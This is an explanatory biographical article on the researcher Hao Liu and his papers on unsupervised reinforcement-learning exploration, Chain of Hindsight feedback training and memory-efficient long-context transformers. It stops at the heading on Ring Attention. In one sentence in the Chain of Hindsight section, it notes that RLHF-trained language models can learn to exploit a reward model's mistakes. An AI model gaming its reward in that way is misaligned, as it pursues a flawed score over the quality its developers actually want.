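# Hao Liu: his career and research, from reinforcement learning to long-context language models

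## Who is Hao Liu, and what is documented about his career?

Hao Liu is a machine-learning researcher who did his doctoral work at the University of California, Berkeley, with Pieter Abbeel, a specialist in robot learning. He is best known for Ring Attention (2023), a method that lets many chips share one very long input to a language model, and for the Large World Model (2024), a set of open models for text and video that he and three colleagues trained with it. Before he worked on long inputs, many of his papers were about software agents that explore their surroundings with no reward to aim for, and in early 2023 he published Chain of Hindsight, a way to train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

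The computer science bibliography dblp lists a hundred researchers named Hao Liu, including one in Stanford's computer science department and another at Tencent's YouTu Lab. The Berkeley researcher is listed as *Hao Liu 0055*, and that entry is the safest guide to what he has written. It contains 24 distinct papers from 2020 to 2025 (counting a preprint and its conference version once), of which 17 appeared at conferences. Liu is first author of 13, and Abbeel is an author of all but one of the 24.

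His account on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, is a less reliable source. It links him to two groups, OpenLM Research and Large World Model, which both fit the rest of his record. But two of the seven papers on the account, from January and November 2024, are missing from dblp's entry for him. Because his name is common, the account alone is not enough evidence to credit him with those two papers.

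### Berkeley, Google and after

Liu's documented career starts in July 2020, when he and Abbeel posted a preprint on contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Neither dblp nor the biography for a talk he gave in 2024 lists the year he entered Berkeley or the university he attended before that.

He gave that talk on 27 March 2024. The announcement, UC San Diego's *Towards a Machine Capable of Learning Everything* (2024), describes him as a final-year PhD candidate in electrical engineering and computer sciences, advised by Abbeel. It also says he had spent two years part-time at Google Brain and DeepMind, the Google laboratories that merged in 2023. Liu and Abbeel's *Behavior From the Void* (2021) gives only Berkeley addresses, but *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022), by Liu,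 Geng and colleagues, supports the account of his Google work by listing him at both Berkeley and Google's Brain Team.

A video title in Lessie's *Pieter Abbeel*, a profile compiled from other sources, lists Liu as guest instructor for the lecture on large language models in Berkeley's spring 2024 course on deep unsupervised learning. UC Berkeley (2024) lists Abbeel and Wilson Yan, one of Liu's regular co-authors, among the course's four instructors.

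Liu was a final-year student in March 2024, so he would normally have finished within months. Dblp lists no dissertation by him, so its title, date and committee remain unconfirmed.

Liu seems to have moved by his next paper. *ElasticTok* (Yan, Mnih and colleagues, 2024), a paper on encoding video compactly, lists him at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, but not at Berkeley. The Carnegie Mellon affiliation may have been added in a later revision, because the version that includes it has the author order of the 2025 conference paper. The project page (*ElasticTok*, Yan, Zaharia and colleagues) has the author order of the first preprint, from October 2024, and names only UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind. Neither version gives Liu's job title, and an affiliation can mean a professorship, a research post or a visit.

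There are few later records of his work. His Ring Attention code was last changed in January 2025, according to *Large Context Attention*, its index page on Ecosyste.ms. The Large World Model paper, *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention* by Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024), was last revised on 3 February 2025. As of 13 March 2026, dblp listed nothing later than his two papers at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. These records don't show where he works now, and the gap isn't good evidence that he stopped doing research, since companies publish only part of what their researchers do.

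### The ideas his papers build on

In reinforcement learning (RL) a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the quantity to maximise is the discounted return

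G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now.

Liu and Abbeel start from a limitation of reinforcement learning (RL). Its agents had beaten people at computer games, but each agent learned for only one reward and had to start from scratch on every new task. Their method is a form of unsupervised RL, in which the agent spends a long period in the environment without a task reward and then a short period with one. During the first period, the agent maximises an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience, for instance from how new a situation is.

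Computer vision and language modelling already had a version of this, under the name of pretraining. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in models that also handle pictures, pieces of an image. In pretraining it guesses the next token, over and over, on a large body of text. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of its guesses,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

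and training adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of that product. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answers.

Forgetful Causal Masking, Liu's 2022 project with Xinyang Geng, changes one detail of this procedure by hiding a random share of the earlier tokens, up to 15 percent, during training. This was meant to make the model rely less on the most recent words and more on distant ones. Liu and colleagues tried it on a version of PaLM, then Google's large language model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, the average score without any examples in the prompt rose from 61.6 to 64.0. About half of that gain comes from BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 52.0 to 62.1. The method requires no extra computation, so even a modest and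 uneven gain is useful.

The network that makes the guesses is nearly always a transformer. It is a stack of layers, each with two main parts: attention, in which tokens draw information from one another, and a feedforward network, which processes each token by itself. For attention, the layer computes three lists of numbers from every token, called its query, its key and its value. It multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of each token *j* that it may use (in a language model, the token itself and those before it), turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights. Leaving out a scaling constant,

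outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

The number of query–key pairs grows with the square of the sequence length, so a thousand tokens make up to a million pairs and a million tokens make up to a trillion. Memory also limits the length, and Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel set out to remove that limit in *RingAttention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*.

Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The models that Liu and Geng trained in 2022 had a context of 1,024 tokens, which is less than two pages of prose. Video needs far more. Yan and colleagues allow 2,048 or 4,096 tokens for every four frames, depending on the type of encoder, so forty seconds of video at 24 frames a second takes roughly half a million or a million tokens.

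Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, not to answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further, still by next-token prediction, on examples of the desired output. Plain SFT doesn't use bad examples, even when people have labelled them as bad. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does. People pick the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The difference between two scores usually represents the log-odds that a person would choose the first answer over the second. RL then trains the language model to write answers that score well, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Chain of Hindsight uses the human comparisons without the RL step, which is a slightly surprising choice given Liu's background.

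### Three phases of work

In the San Diego talk, Liu presented his research as a single project aimed at the "architectural bottlenecks of learning from everything". The 24 papers are less unified than that, and fall into three phases that overlap considerably. Ten of them date from 2023, when the second phase was ending and the third had begun.

From 2020 to 2022 he worked mostly on RL. In 2021 he wrote two papers with Abbeel as his only co-author, APT and APS, on pretraining an agent by having it explore. UC San Diego's biography singles these out from his earlier work. Michael Laskin led two more papers on the same theme, a benchmark for unsupervised RL (Liu is third of nine authors) and a method called Contrastive Intrinsic Control (second of six). *Palm up* (2022), the one paper without Abbeel, lists Liu first and includes Volodymyr Mnih as a co-author. Mnih had led DeepMind's well-known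 work on a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image.

Liu began moving towards language models in 2022, mostly working with Geng. The two share first authorship of Forgetful Causal Masking, and they also worked on a masked model for images and text together, with Geng as first author. In 2023 they released OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA language model. Over the same period, Liu also worked on learning from feedback. He posted Chain of Hindsight in February 2023 with Carmelo Sferrazza and Abbeel, and in the same month he was second author, after Kimin Lee, of a paper that applied human feedback to models that generate images. Lee is a co-author of five of the 24 papers, some about RL and some about feedback. Liu is fourth of ten authors on DPOK, the follow-up about image generation, so his part in that line of work was probably smaller than a list of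 titles would suggest.

The third phase began in May 2023 with Liu and Abbeel's *Blockwise Parallel Transformers for Large Context Models*, which made it possible to train on sequences 32 times longer than a standard transformer could handle. The experiments covered RL tasks as well as language, continuing Liu's earlier interest. Matei Zaharia, a Berkeley computer scientist, joined for Ring Attention that October and has co-authored every paper on long inputs since. In a lesser-known preprint that month, the same three researchers returned to exploration, this time as a source of training data for AI systems.

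Wilson Yan is Liu's collaborator on video. In early 2023, they wrote a paper on matching images to text without labelled pairs. Yan was second author of the Large World Model paper, which appeared in February 2024 and was published at ICLR a year later. He was also first author of ElasticTok, with Liu last. In this field, the last author is usually the person who supervised the work. ElasticTok, which Abbeel, Zaharia and Mnih also co-wrote, is the only paper in Liu's dblp entry that lists him last.

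## What did he work on in reinforcement learning?

In his early papers with Abbeel, Liu studied what an agent can usefully learn before it has a task. They designed an intrinsic reward to encourage exploration, because an agent that has visited nearly every state has probably visited the ones that a later task will reward.

The difficulty is working out where the agent has already been. Older methods give the agent a bonus for reaching rarely visited states, so they must estimate how often each state occurs. This is hard to do from screen images because few of them match pixel for pixel. When Liu and Abbeel pretrained simulated robots with such a bonus, the robots did no better than ones trained from scratch.

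### Active Pre-Training

Active Pre-Training (APT), the method of *Behavior From the Void*, measures distances instead. An encoder network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, 15 in the paper's experiments. To train it, APT makes two randomly shifted and recoloured copies of each image in a batch, and adjusts the network until the two copies land closer to each other than to copies of other images. For each state in a batch drawn from the agent's memory, APT then finds the k nearest states in the compressed space and pays the reward

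r = log(1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖ᵐ)

where z is the state's code, the zⱼ are its neighbours' codes and m is the number of dimensions. DrQ, an existing algorithm for learning from images, trains the policy on this reward in place of a task reward.

Rewarding distance raises the entropy of the states visited, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its visits. Entropy is the average of −log p(z), where p(z) is the density of visits around z. If the k-th nearest of n stored states lies at distance d from z, a ball of radius d around z holds about k of the n states, so the density is roughly k/n divided by the ball's volume. In m dimensions the volume is proportional to dᵐ, so −log p(z) is roughly m log d plus a constant, and averaging this over all states estimates the entropy. Liu and Abbeel average over all k neighbours because they found this more stable than using the k-th alone. They add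 1 inside the logarithm for numerical stability.

In a simplified example with three neighbours and no exponent, a state in a familiar area might have neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.4, so the reward is log 1.4, or about 0.34. A state in a new area, with neighbours at 2, 3 and 4, gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.39. If the agent keeps returning there, its memory fills with similar states, the distances shrink and the reward falls. The reward therefore changes during training, which Liu and Abbeel acknowledge makes it harder to optimise. With an exponent of 15, the farthest neighbour in the new area would contribute nearly 99 percent of the sum, so the full formula is much more sensitive to a single distant neighbour.

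In the main test, the agent played Atari games for 250 million steps with the score hidden, then for 100,000 steps (just under two hours of play) with the score visible. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 100, APT's median over 26 games was 47.5, compared with 26.8 for DrQ without pretraining. Both agents had 100,000 steps with the score, but APT had first played for 2,500 times as long without it. APT is therefore efficient only if practice without a reward is easy to provide, as it is in a simulator.

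Liu and Abbeel also tested which parts of the method mattered. Using randomly chosen neighbours instead of the nearest ones lowered the median to 20.8, below DrQ's. With an untrained encoder, the median was 33.2. Making two training updates per step instead of one, a change unrelated to exploration, accounted for six points of the full score.

### APS: exploration with a task in mind

APT produces a single exploration policy and provides no way to select a particular behaviour. Liu and Abbeel (2021) added a way to do this in *APS*, using successor features. *APS* describes each state by a list of features φ(s) and assumes that the reward in any task is a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·w, where w is the task vector. The value of an action is then ψ(s, a)·w, where the successor features ψ are the expected discounted sum of the features the agent will encounter from then on. An agent that has learned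 ψ needs only w to estimate the value of every action in a new task.

During pretraining there is no task, so APS draws task vectors at random and maximises the mutual information between the vector z and the states s that the agent visits:

I(s; z) = H(s) − H(s | z)

The first term is the entropy of all the states visited, and the second is the entropy that remains once the task vector is known. If an agent visits eight rooms equally often, H(s) is 3 bits. If each of four task vectors leads to its own pair of rooms, knowing the vector leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 bits. The agent should visit a wide range of states overall but behave predictably for any one vector.

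APS uses APT's reward for the first term. For the second, it adds φ(s)·w, which is high when the state's features φ(s) point in the direction of the task vector w. VISR, an earlier method with successor features, wrote the objective in the equivalent form H(z) − H(z | s). But VISR draws z from a fixed distribution, so H(z) is constant and nothing directly rewards the agent for finding new states.

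Liu and Abbeel tested this diagnosis in a small grid world where the agent had to fetch keys to open passages. VISR did better than APT with one key but worse with two, which required more exploration.

On Atari, APS trained for the same 250 million steps without a score. It then spent up to 40,000 of the 100,000 scored steps trying random task vectors, estimated w from the rewards by linear regression, and used the other 60,000 for fine-tuning. The table gives the results reported in the APS paper, including those for SPR, a strong method that uses no pretraining.

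| Method | Steps without a score | Median | Mean | Games above human level (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | none | 26.8 | 35.7 | 2 |
| SPR | none | 41.5 | 70.4 | 7 |
| VISR | 250 million | 12.4 | 64.3 | 6 |
| APT | 250 million | 47.5 | 69.6 | 7 |
| APS | 250 million | 58.8 | 99.0 | 8 |

APS scored higher than APT on 17 of the 26 games but far lower on some of the others, such as Alien, where it scored 935 points to APT's 2,615.

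The medians are more reliable than the means. The APT paper gives two different means for VISR on these games, 64.3 and 128.1, and the higher one would put VISR ahead of APS. Liu and Abbeel's rerun of VISR, which used the same fine-tuning as APS, is a fairer comparison and reached a mean of 69.0 and a median of 31.9.

The APT paper is also inconsistent about how many games APT played above human level. The text gives 8 of 26 games and 15 of the full set of 57, but the tables show 7 and 12. The higher figures also appear in the APS paper, so they may have been copied by mistake from one paper into the other.

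### The benchmark and its limits

Researchers had tested methods like these on different tasks and with different learning algorithms, which made the results hard to compare. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), which Liu co-authored, compared eight of them under the same conditions. The benchmark has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker must stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot must stand, walk, run and jump, and an arm must reach four positions. Each agent explores for up to two million steps without a reward and then has 100,000 steps to learn a task. A score of 100 percent means the agent did as well as one that trained on the task for two million steps.

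ICM, Disagreement and RND reward the agent for reaching states where its predictions are wrong or uncertain. APT and ProtoRL reward it for reaching varied states, and DIAYN, SMM and APS learn distinct skills. The best of the eight methods reached 40 to 70 percent. When the agents received exact positions and speeds instead of images, training from scratch did about as well as most of them. The skill-learning group did worst overall.

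More exploration often didn't help either. In 9 of 18 comparisons, results stayed flat or got worse as pretraining went on, which Laskin and colleagues considered potentially the biggest drawback of the approach. With Liu's APS method, the walker's running score fell from 428 after 100,000 steps of pretraining to 134 after two million. An agent with no pretraining scored 325. With his other method, APT, the score for walking on four legs rose from 173 to 770 over the same span.

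Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix skill learning with *Contrastive Intrinsic Control* (CIC). They argued that earlier methods allowed too few skills. For example, in a grid of 100 cells, an agent with four skills can use each one to reach a different neighbouring cell. The skills are then perfectly distinguishable, so the mutual information is at its maximum, but the agent has explored only four cells. CIC describes each skill with 64 numbers, compared with 10 in APS, and trains a network to match each move from one state to the next with the skill that produced it.

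CIC averaged 0.77 of the expert score over the middle half of its runs, compared with 0.43 for APS and 0.65 for both ProtoRL and APT. That is 79 percent higher than APS but only 18 percent higher than the older APT.

The paper's own tests suggest that much of the gain came from combining APT's reward with a better representation. The entropy term alone worked best as a reward, scoring 0.78, and adding a reward for distinguishable skills lowered the score to 0.62. But the matching network was also necessary, since the policy collapsed without it in a test on the four-legged robot. Both tests used only three runs per task. CIC led clearly on the walker and the arm, but APT scored higher on three of the four tasks for the four-legged robot.

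Less than a year after URLB's release, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal scores on the image version, which had been the harder one. The limits URLB exposed were therefore partly those of the 2021 methods. According to the same paper, one weakness of the benchmark is that the environment barely changes between exploration and fine-tuning, which favours methods that learn a model of it.

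### From exploring agents to pretrained transformers

In 2022 Liu's work turned towards learning from large collections of data. He was third author of *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), in which Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used exploration to build such a collection. They let agents explore without a reward, labelled the recorded experience with a task's reward, and trained a new policy on the recording alone. With this data, ordinary RL algorithms matched or beat ones designed for learning from recordings. *Palm up* (2022) also used exploration for pretraining, but according to its subtitle, the "playing" takes place in a latent manifold, a space of compressed codes.

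Three other papers from that year dropped exploration as the training method and had transformers learn from existing data:

- Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Masked Autoencoders Learn Transferable Representations*, hid 75 percent of an image's patches and of its caption's words, and trained one network to restore both. A simple classifier on top of the network's features recognised 61.3 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 44.6 percent after training on the images alone and 69.0 percent for CLIP, which needs every image to have a caption. Liu shared first authorship with Geng and led the project.
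- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Autoencoding for Scalable and Generalizable Decision Making*, did the same with recorded states and actions, hiding between 15 and 95 percent of them. Given a start and a goal, the network fills in the actions between. It came closer to the goals than GPT-style models on most tasks, but only matched them when fine-tuned on a reward. Fangchen Liu and Hao Liu contributed equally.
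- Liu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction-Following Agents with Multimodal Transformer*, used the image-and-text network from the work with Geng to control a simulated robot arm in 74 tasks. The policy copies demonstrations, so it involves no trial and error. In a button-pushing task with ten demonstrations per variation, it followed 81.5 percent of instructions it had not seen in training, compared with 76.8 percent for a similar policy built on CLIP.

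They gave scale as the reason for the change. The paper on masked decisions begins with the aim of building agents that learn from large and varied data, as language and vision models do. The robot-arm paper adds that pretrained models draw on more data than is usually available in RL and robotics. URLB's results probably also contributed to Liu's change, because longer exploration often failed to help, but this is an inference from the results and the dates.

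Other researchers have since developed instruction-following robots much further. *InstructVLA* (2025) adapts a pretrained vision-language model to robot control with 650,000 annotated examples, and tests it on 80 tasks without task-specific training. It is in the same broad line of work as Liu's robot-arm paper, but that doesn't show that his paper influenced it.

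## How did he train language models from feedback, and how well did it work?

Liu's main work on feedback is Chain of Hindsight (CoH). It reuses random masking from Forgetful Causal Masking (FCM), his 2022 project with Xinyang Geng.

### Hiding tokens during training

The tokens that FCM hides stay in the sequence, but attention skips them. Training then maximises

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | the visible tokens before xᵢ)

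The marker that opens each text is always visible. If it were hidden, a token near the start might have nothing to attend to, which can make training unstable.

The gain depended on the masking rate. Liu and colleagues used random rates of up to 15 percent to raise a 1-billion-parameter model's average SuperGLUE score, without examples in the prompt, from 55.7 to 59.2. A fixed rate of 15 percent gave no improvement, with a score of 55.6, and random rates of up to 30 percent gave 57.3. Replacing the hidden tokens with a visible placeholder gave 57.4, possibly because the placeholders appear in training but not in use. These differences are small for a benchmark that includes two tests with no more than 100 validation questions each, so the exact ranking of the variants is uncertain.

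The overall improvement is better supported. On 19 language tasks where the models were given no examples, masking helped the 1-billion-parameter model on 17 and the 8-billion-parameter model on 15. It also raised the larger model's fine-tuned SuperGLUE score from 80.7 to 83.1. A variant that feeds in each text twice, so that the model can find hidden words in the first copy, reached 87.8 but took 140 hours to train instead of 100.

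Zhuang, Jia and colleagues later took a similar approach in *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction* (2025), masking a small fraction of the input during next-token training and aiming to improve how well models retrieve key information from their context.

### How Chain of Hindsight works

In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024) fine-tune language models on people's comparisons of two answers to a question, written out as text. They propose this as an alternative to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers, which they criticise for wasting data, and to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they criticise for relying on imperfect rewards.

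Take the question "Why is the sky blue?" and two answers, "It reflects the sea" and "Air scatters blue light more than red light". A person prefers the second. CoH joins everything into one sequence: the question, the phrase "An unhelpful answer:", the first answer, the phrase "A helpful answer:", and the second answer. The model then trains on the whole sequence with the objective

maximise Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | the visible tokens before xᵢ)

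where mᵢ is 1 for tokens in the answers and 0 for tokens in the question and the feedback phrases. If each word is one token, twelve terms count. Four of them train the model to give the wrong explanation after "unhelpful", and eight train it to give the right one after "helpful", with the wrong one still in view. In use, the prompt is the question followed by "A helpful answer:".

A better answer often repeats much of the worse one, so a model could score well by copying it. To prevent this, CoH randomly hides some of the earlier tokens, as FCM does. It also mixes in ordinary pretraining text, weighted separately in the objective, so that the model keeps its general language ability.

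The method's most attractive feature is probably that it takes feedback as words, so a comment such as "too long" can go into the sequence as easily as a ranking. A reward model, by contrast, reduces all feedback to one number.

One drawback of CoH is that it never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer when a good one is requested. It raises the probability of the bad answer after the "unhelpful" label and relies on the model to distinguish the two labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a Stanford group published a few months after CoH's first version, also avoids a separate reward model and RL, but its objective increases the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one for the same prompt.

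### The original evidence

Liu and his co-authors fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three public collections of human comparisons. The first covers summaries of Reddit posts, the second conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the third long answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could search the web. The baselines included SFT on the preferred answers, SFT with labels for good and bad, SFT with a penalty on the bad answers, and RLHF with PPO, the standard RL algorithm for RLHF at the time.

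CoH scored higher than these baselines on automatic measures of summarisation and dialogue, and human evaluators clearly preferred its output. The paper acknowledges two limitations. Joining several answers makes the sequences longer, so training on them takes more compute. The evaluation also relied heavily on paid human raters, because automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference summary are less reliable.

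Human preference is the right measure here, but Liu's work on Koala gives a reason for caution. In April 2023 he helped Geng and others build this chatbot by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on conversations, many of them with ChatGPT. Koala used the same kind of "helpful" and "unhelpful" labels as CoH for data with human ratings. Crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as ChatGPT's in over half of the comparisons. But a version trained only on the ChatGPT conversations did slightly better than the version that also used the labelled data, so Koala isn't evidence that the labels helped.

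A month later, several of the same researchers published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, with Liu as fifth of eight authors. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, and raters again found the results competitive with the original. More targeted tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but had closed little of the gap in factual accuracy or in ability on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. The CoH raters' preference could therefore also partly reflect how its answers were written, though this finding doesn't refute their verdict, because they judged different models on different criteria.

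### Does it beat RLHF?

CoH beat one implementation of RLHF on a 6-billion-parameter model. This is limited evidence that CoH is better in general, because RLHF results vary a lot with the reward model, the settings and the number of prompts.

In a later experiment, PPO did better with more prompts. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Training on 17,333 examples lowered its average score over seven tests slightly, from 31.7 to 31.5, while training on 84,908 raised it to 33.1. PPO learns by trial and error and doesn't use the answers in the dataset, so giving every method the same small dataset puts PPO at a disadvantage.

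A fixed dataset also limits what CoH can learn. A model that has learned the "helpful" label perfectly will write answers like the ones people preferred, and the objective doesn't reward it for doing better. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve and a rater always picks the better of two. The preferred answers will then average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and so will the perfectly trained CoH model's answers. Picking the best of 16 answers would give an average of 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, if the judge were reliable.

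RLHF can go beyond the dataset in the same way, because it generates new answers and scores them. But the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a danger that CoH avoids. A model trained with CoH might also give better answers than its examples on some questions by combining what it learned from others, but CoH has no way to search for better answers.

Liu's work on image generators used both supervised fine-tuning and RL. In the first paper, led by Kimin Lee in February 2023, people judged whether generated pictures matched their descriptions. The researchers fitted a reward model to these judgements, then fine-tuned the generator on existing images, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. DPOK, the May 2023 follow-up, used online RL, in which the generator keeps producing new images and learning from their scores. It generally did better than supervised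 fine-tuning on both image quality and fit to the description. Text may behave differently, but this result counts against the idea that supervised training makes RL unnecessary.

### What later comparisons found

Two other groups used CoH as a baseline within the year, and neither found it better than plain SFT on the measure closest to human preference.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. They scored the answers with a reward model they had not used in training. They also ran the test on datasets enlarged with a third answer to each question, from Alpaca or ChatGPT. The table shows the average rewards, and PRO is their method.

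| Method | Original pairs | With an Alpaca answer | With a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.83 | not listed | not listed |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| CoH | 45.00 | 47.15 | 55.58 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

CoH came last on all three datasets. RLHF was barely better than SFT on the original pairs, which suggests a weak RLHF baseline, but CoH still scored about four points lower. On the harmlessness questions, CoH scored 45.47, while LLaMA without fine-tuning scored 51.16. This may be because CoH also trains on the harmful answers and the labels didn't keep them fully separate.

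On the original pairs, CoH had a low reward but the highest BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that imitates its data closely. The results with ChatGPT's answers also fit the argument about fixed data. Better examples raised CoH's average by more than ten points, but no method in the table matched ChatGPT's average of 68.48.

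Guo and colleagues reported a more favourable result for CoH, an average of 32.7, equal to DPO's, but they appear to have swapped CoH's average with that of another method, RRHF. Their formula multiplies the reward score by ten and subtracts the score on a test of social bias from 100 before averaging. CoH's seven scores then average 31.3, the figure listed for RRHF, and RRHF's average 32.7. The corrected average puts CoH below DPO and slightly below the Alpaca model it started from.

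However, the average gives little weight to CoH's strengths on two sets of open-ended questions, because their scores only go up to 10. CoH scored 8.3 and 8.1 on these, ahead of DPO (8.0 and 7.7) and of PPO on the same data (7.6 and 7.4). Its largest losses were on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the score dropped from 33.7 to 28.2, and on a test of gender bias.

Plain SFT did slightly better than CoH on both sets of open-ended questions. It also had a higher average reward, 4.56 compared with 4.24. The reward comparison unfairly favours SFT, because Guo and colleagues chose the SFT model with the best reward on the test set.

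They also ran CoH without its masking or the pretraining text. They dropped the masking because their dataset was smaller than Liu's. But each of their pairs consists of an answer from Alpaca and ChatGPT's light revision of it, so the two answers share many words. Copying is easiest with such pairs, so masking should help most there, and the full method might have done better.

Each paper proposed its own method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that CoH is generally better than RLHF or reliably better than SFT. CoH's original results may well be correct for GPT-J on those datasets, but they did not hold for the LLaMA models.

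Published training recipes have since used other methods. Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI in late 2024, used SFT, then DPO, then RL on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, relied heavily on RL with automatic checks of mathematics and code. The reward in such tasks is much harder to exploit than a model of human preferences, which removes part of the case Liu and his co-authors made against RL. CoH's central idea, labelling data by quality, is still a low-compute option for a team that has rated answers but no means of running RL.

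### Feedback for agents, and exploration for language models

Liu and Abbeel also applied CoH to agents, the subject they had started with. Their Agentic Transformer, published in May 2023, replaces the two answers with several attempts at a task, arranged from the lowest total reward to the highest. The transformer learns to predict the actions in this sequence, so it is trained on the differences between poor attempts and better ones. In use, it can make several attempts and keep the earlier ones in its context.

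The method did about as well as established RL algorithms on standard datasets of recorded experience, and better than earlier transformers trained by imitation. Ordering attempts by reward suits this setting well because the total reward is an exact number that makes clear which attempt was better, while people can disagree about which answer is better.

OpenLLaMA, which Liu and Geng released in the same period, had a more practical purpose. Meta had restricted its LLaMA models to research use, so they trained replacements with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public data and released them under a licence that allows commercial use. (OpenLLaMA2, the software that Guo and colleagues used for PPO, comes from another group.)

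By October 2023 Liu was working on the shortage of good training data. *Exploration with Principles for Diverse AI Supervision*, written with Matei Zaharia and Abbeel, applies the idea behind his early RL work to text. One language model, the actor, writes new problems and solutions. A second, the critic, uses written principles about what counts as new to compare them with the actor's earlier output and suggest how to make the next ones different. The critic replaces the distance between states that APT used to measure novelty.

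Training on the resulting data improved performance on mathematical reasoning. The approach addresses a weakness of CoH, which can only learn from answers that somebody has already written and rated. But new solutions may be wrong, and a model trained on its own output can repeat its mistakes, so the method depends on being able to filter out wrong solutions.

Liu has made no known public statements on AI risk or AI governance. The closest he has come is in the abstract of the CoH paper, where he and his colleagues call learning from human preferences important for aligning language models "with human and social values".

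## How did he extend transformers to a million tokens, and what did he think should come next?

Each attempt the Agentic Transformer reads takes up 4,000 tokens, so a sequence of 32 attempts has 128,000 tokens, which is too many for a standard transformer to train on. Liu's next papers dealt with this problem.

### Why memory limits context length

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. For each head, a standard program stores the score of every query with every key. A million tokens produce a trillion scores per head, which take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's A100, a common training chip in 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

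Other researchers had already found a way to avoid storing the scores. The output of attention is one sum divided by another, Σ exp(q·k)v over Σ exp(q·k), and a program can build up both sums one block of tokens at a time. Suppose the first block has two tokens with exponentials 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20, and the second has one token with exponential 4 and value 40. The first block adds 70 to the numerator and 4 to the denominator, and the second adds 160 and 4. The output is 230/8 = 28.75, exactly what ordinary attention gives. The program can discard each block's scores as it goes. FlashAttention (2022) is the best-known program of this kind.

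That left the feedforward network as the part that used the most working memory. Let b be the number of sequences in a batch, s their length in tokens, and h the hidden size, the number of values representing each token inside the model. At two bytes per value, a layer's output takes 2bsh bytes. But the feedforward network temporarily expands each token to 4h values, so memory peaks at 8bsh bytes.

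Liu and Abbeel (2023) removed this peak in *Blockwise Parallel Transformer for Large Context Models*. The feedforward network handles each token separately, so it can run before attention has finished the whole sequence. The Blockwise Parallel Transformer (BPT) takes one block of queries, goes through all the blocks of keys and values, and immediately applies the feedforward network to the result. It then stores the output and moves on to the next block of queries. Only one block of c tokens is expanded at a time, which takes 8bch bytes. When s is much larger than c, the peak is therefore just the layer's output, 2bsh. With h = 4,096 and one sequence of 131,072 tokens, the peak drops from 4.3 gigabytes to 1.1.

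Total memory falls much less, because memory must also hold the model's parameters and the optimiser state during training. For a 3-billion-parameter model on one A100 with 65,536 tokens, the total fell from 75 gigabytes to 70. Even so, BPT could train on sequences two to four times as long as memory-efficient attention alone could, at about the same speed. The abstract's claim of sequences 32 times longer than a standard transformer's is harder to support, since every row in the paper's table of maximum lengths shows a factor of 8. In the later Ring Attention paper, BPT reaches a factor of 32 in only one configuration.

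With BPT the Agentic Transformer could read 32 attempts instead of 4, and its average score over six tasks rose from 83.0 to 111.1.

### Ring Attention

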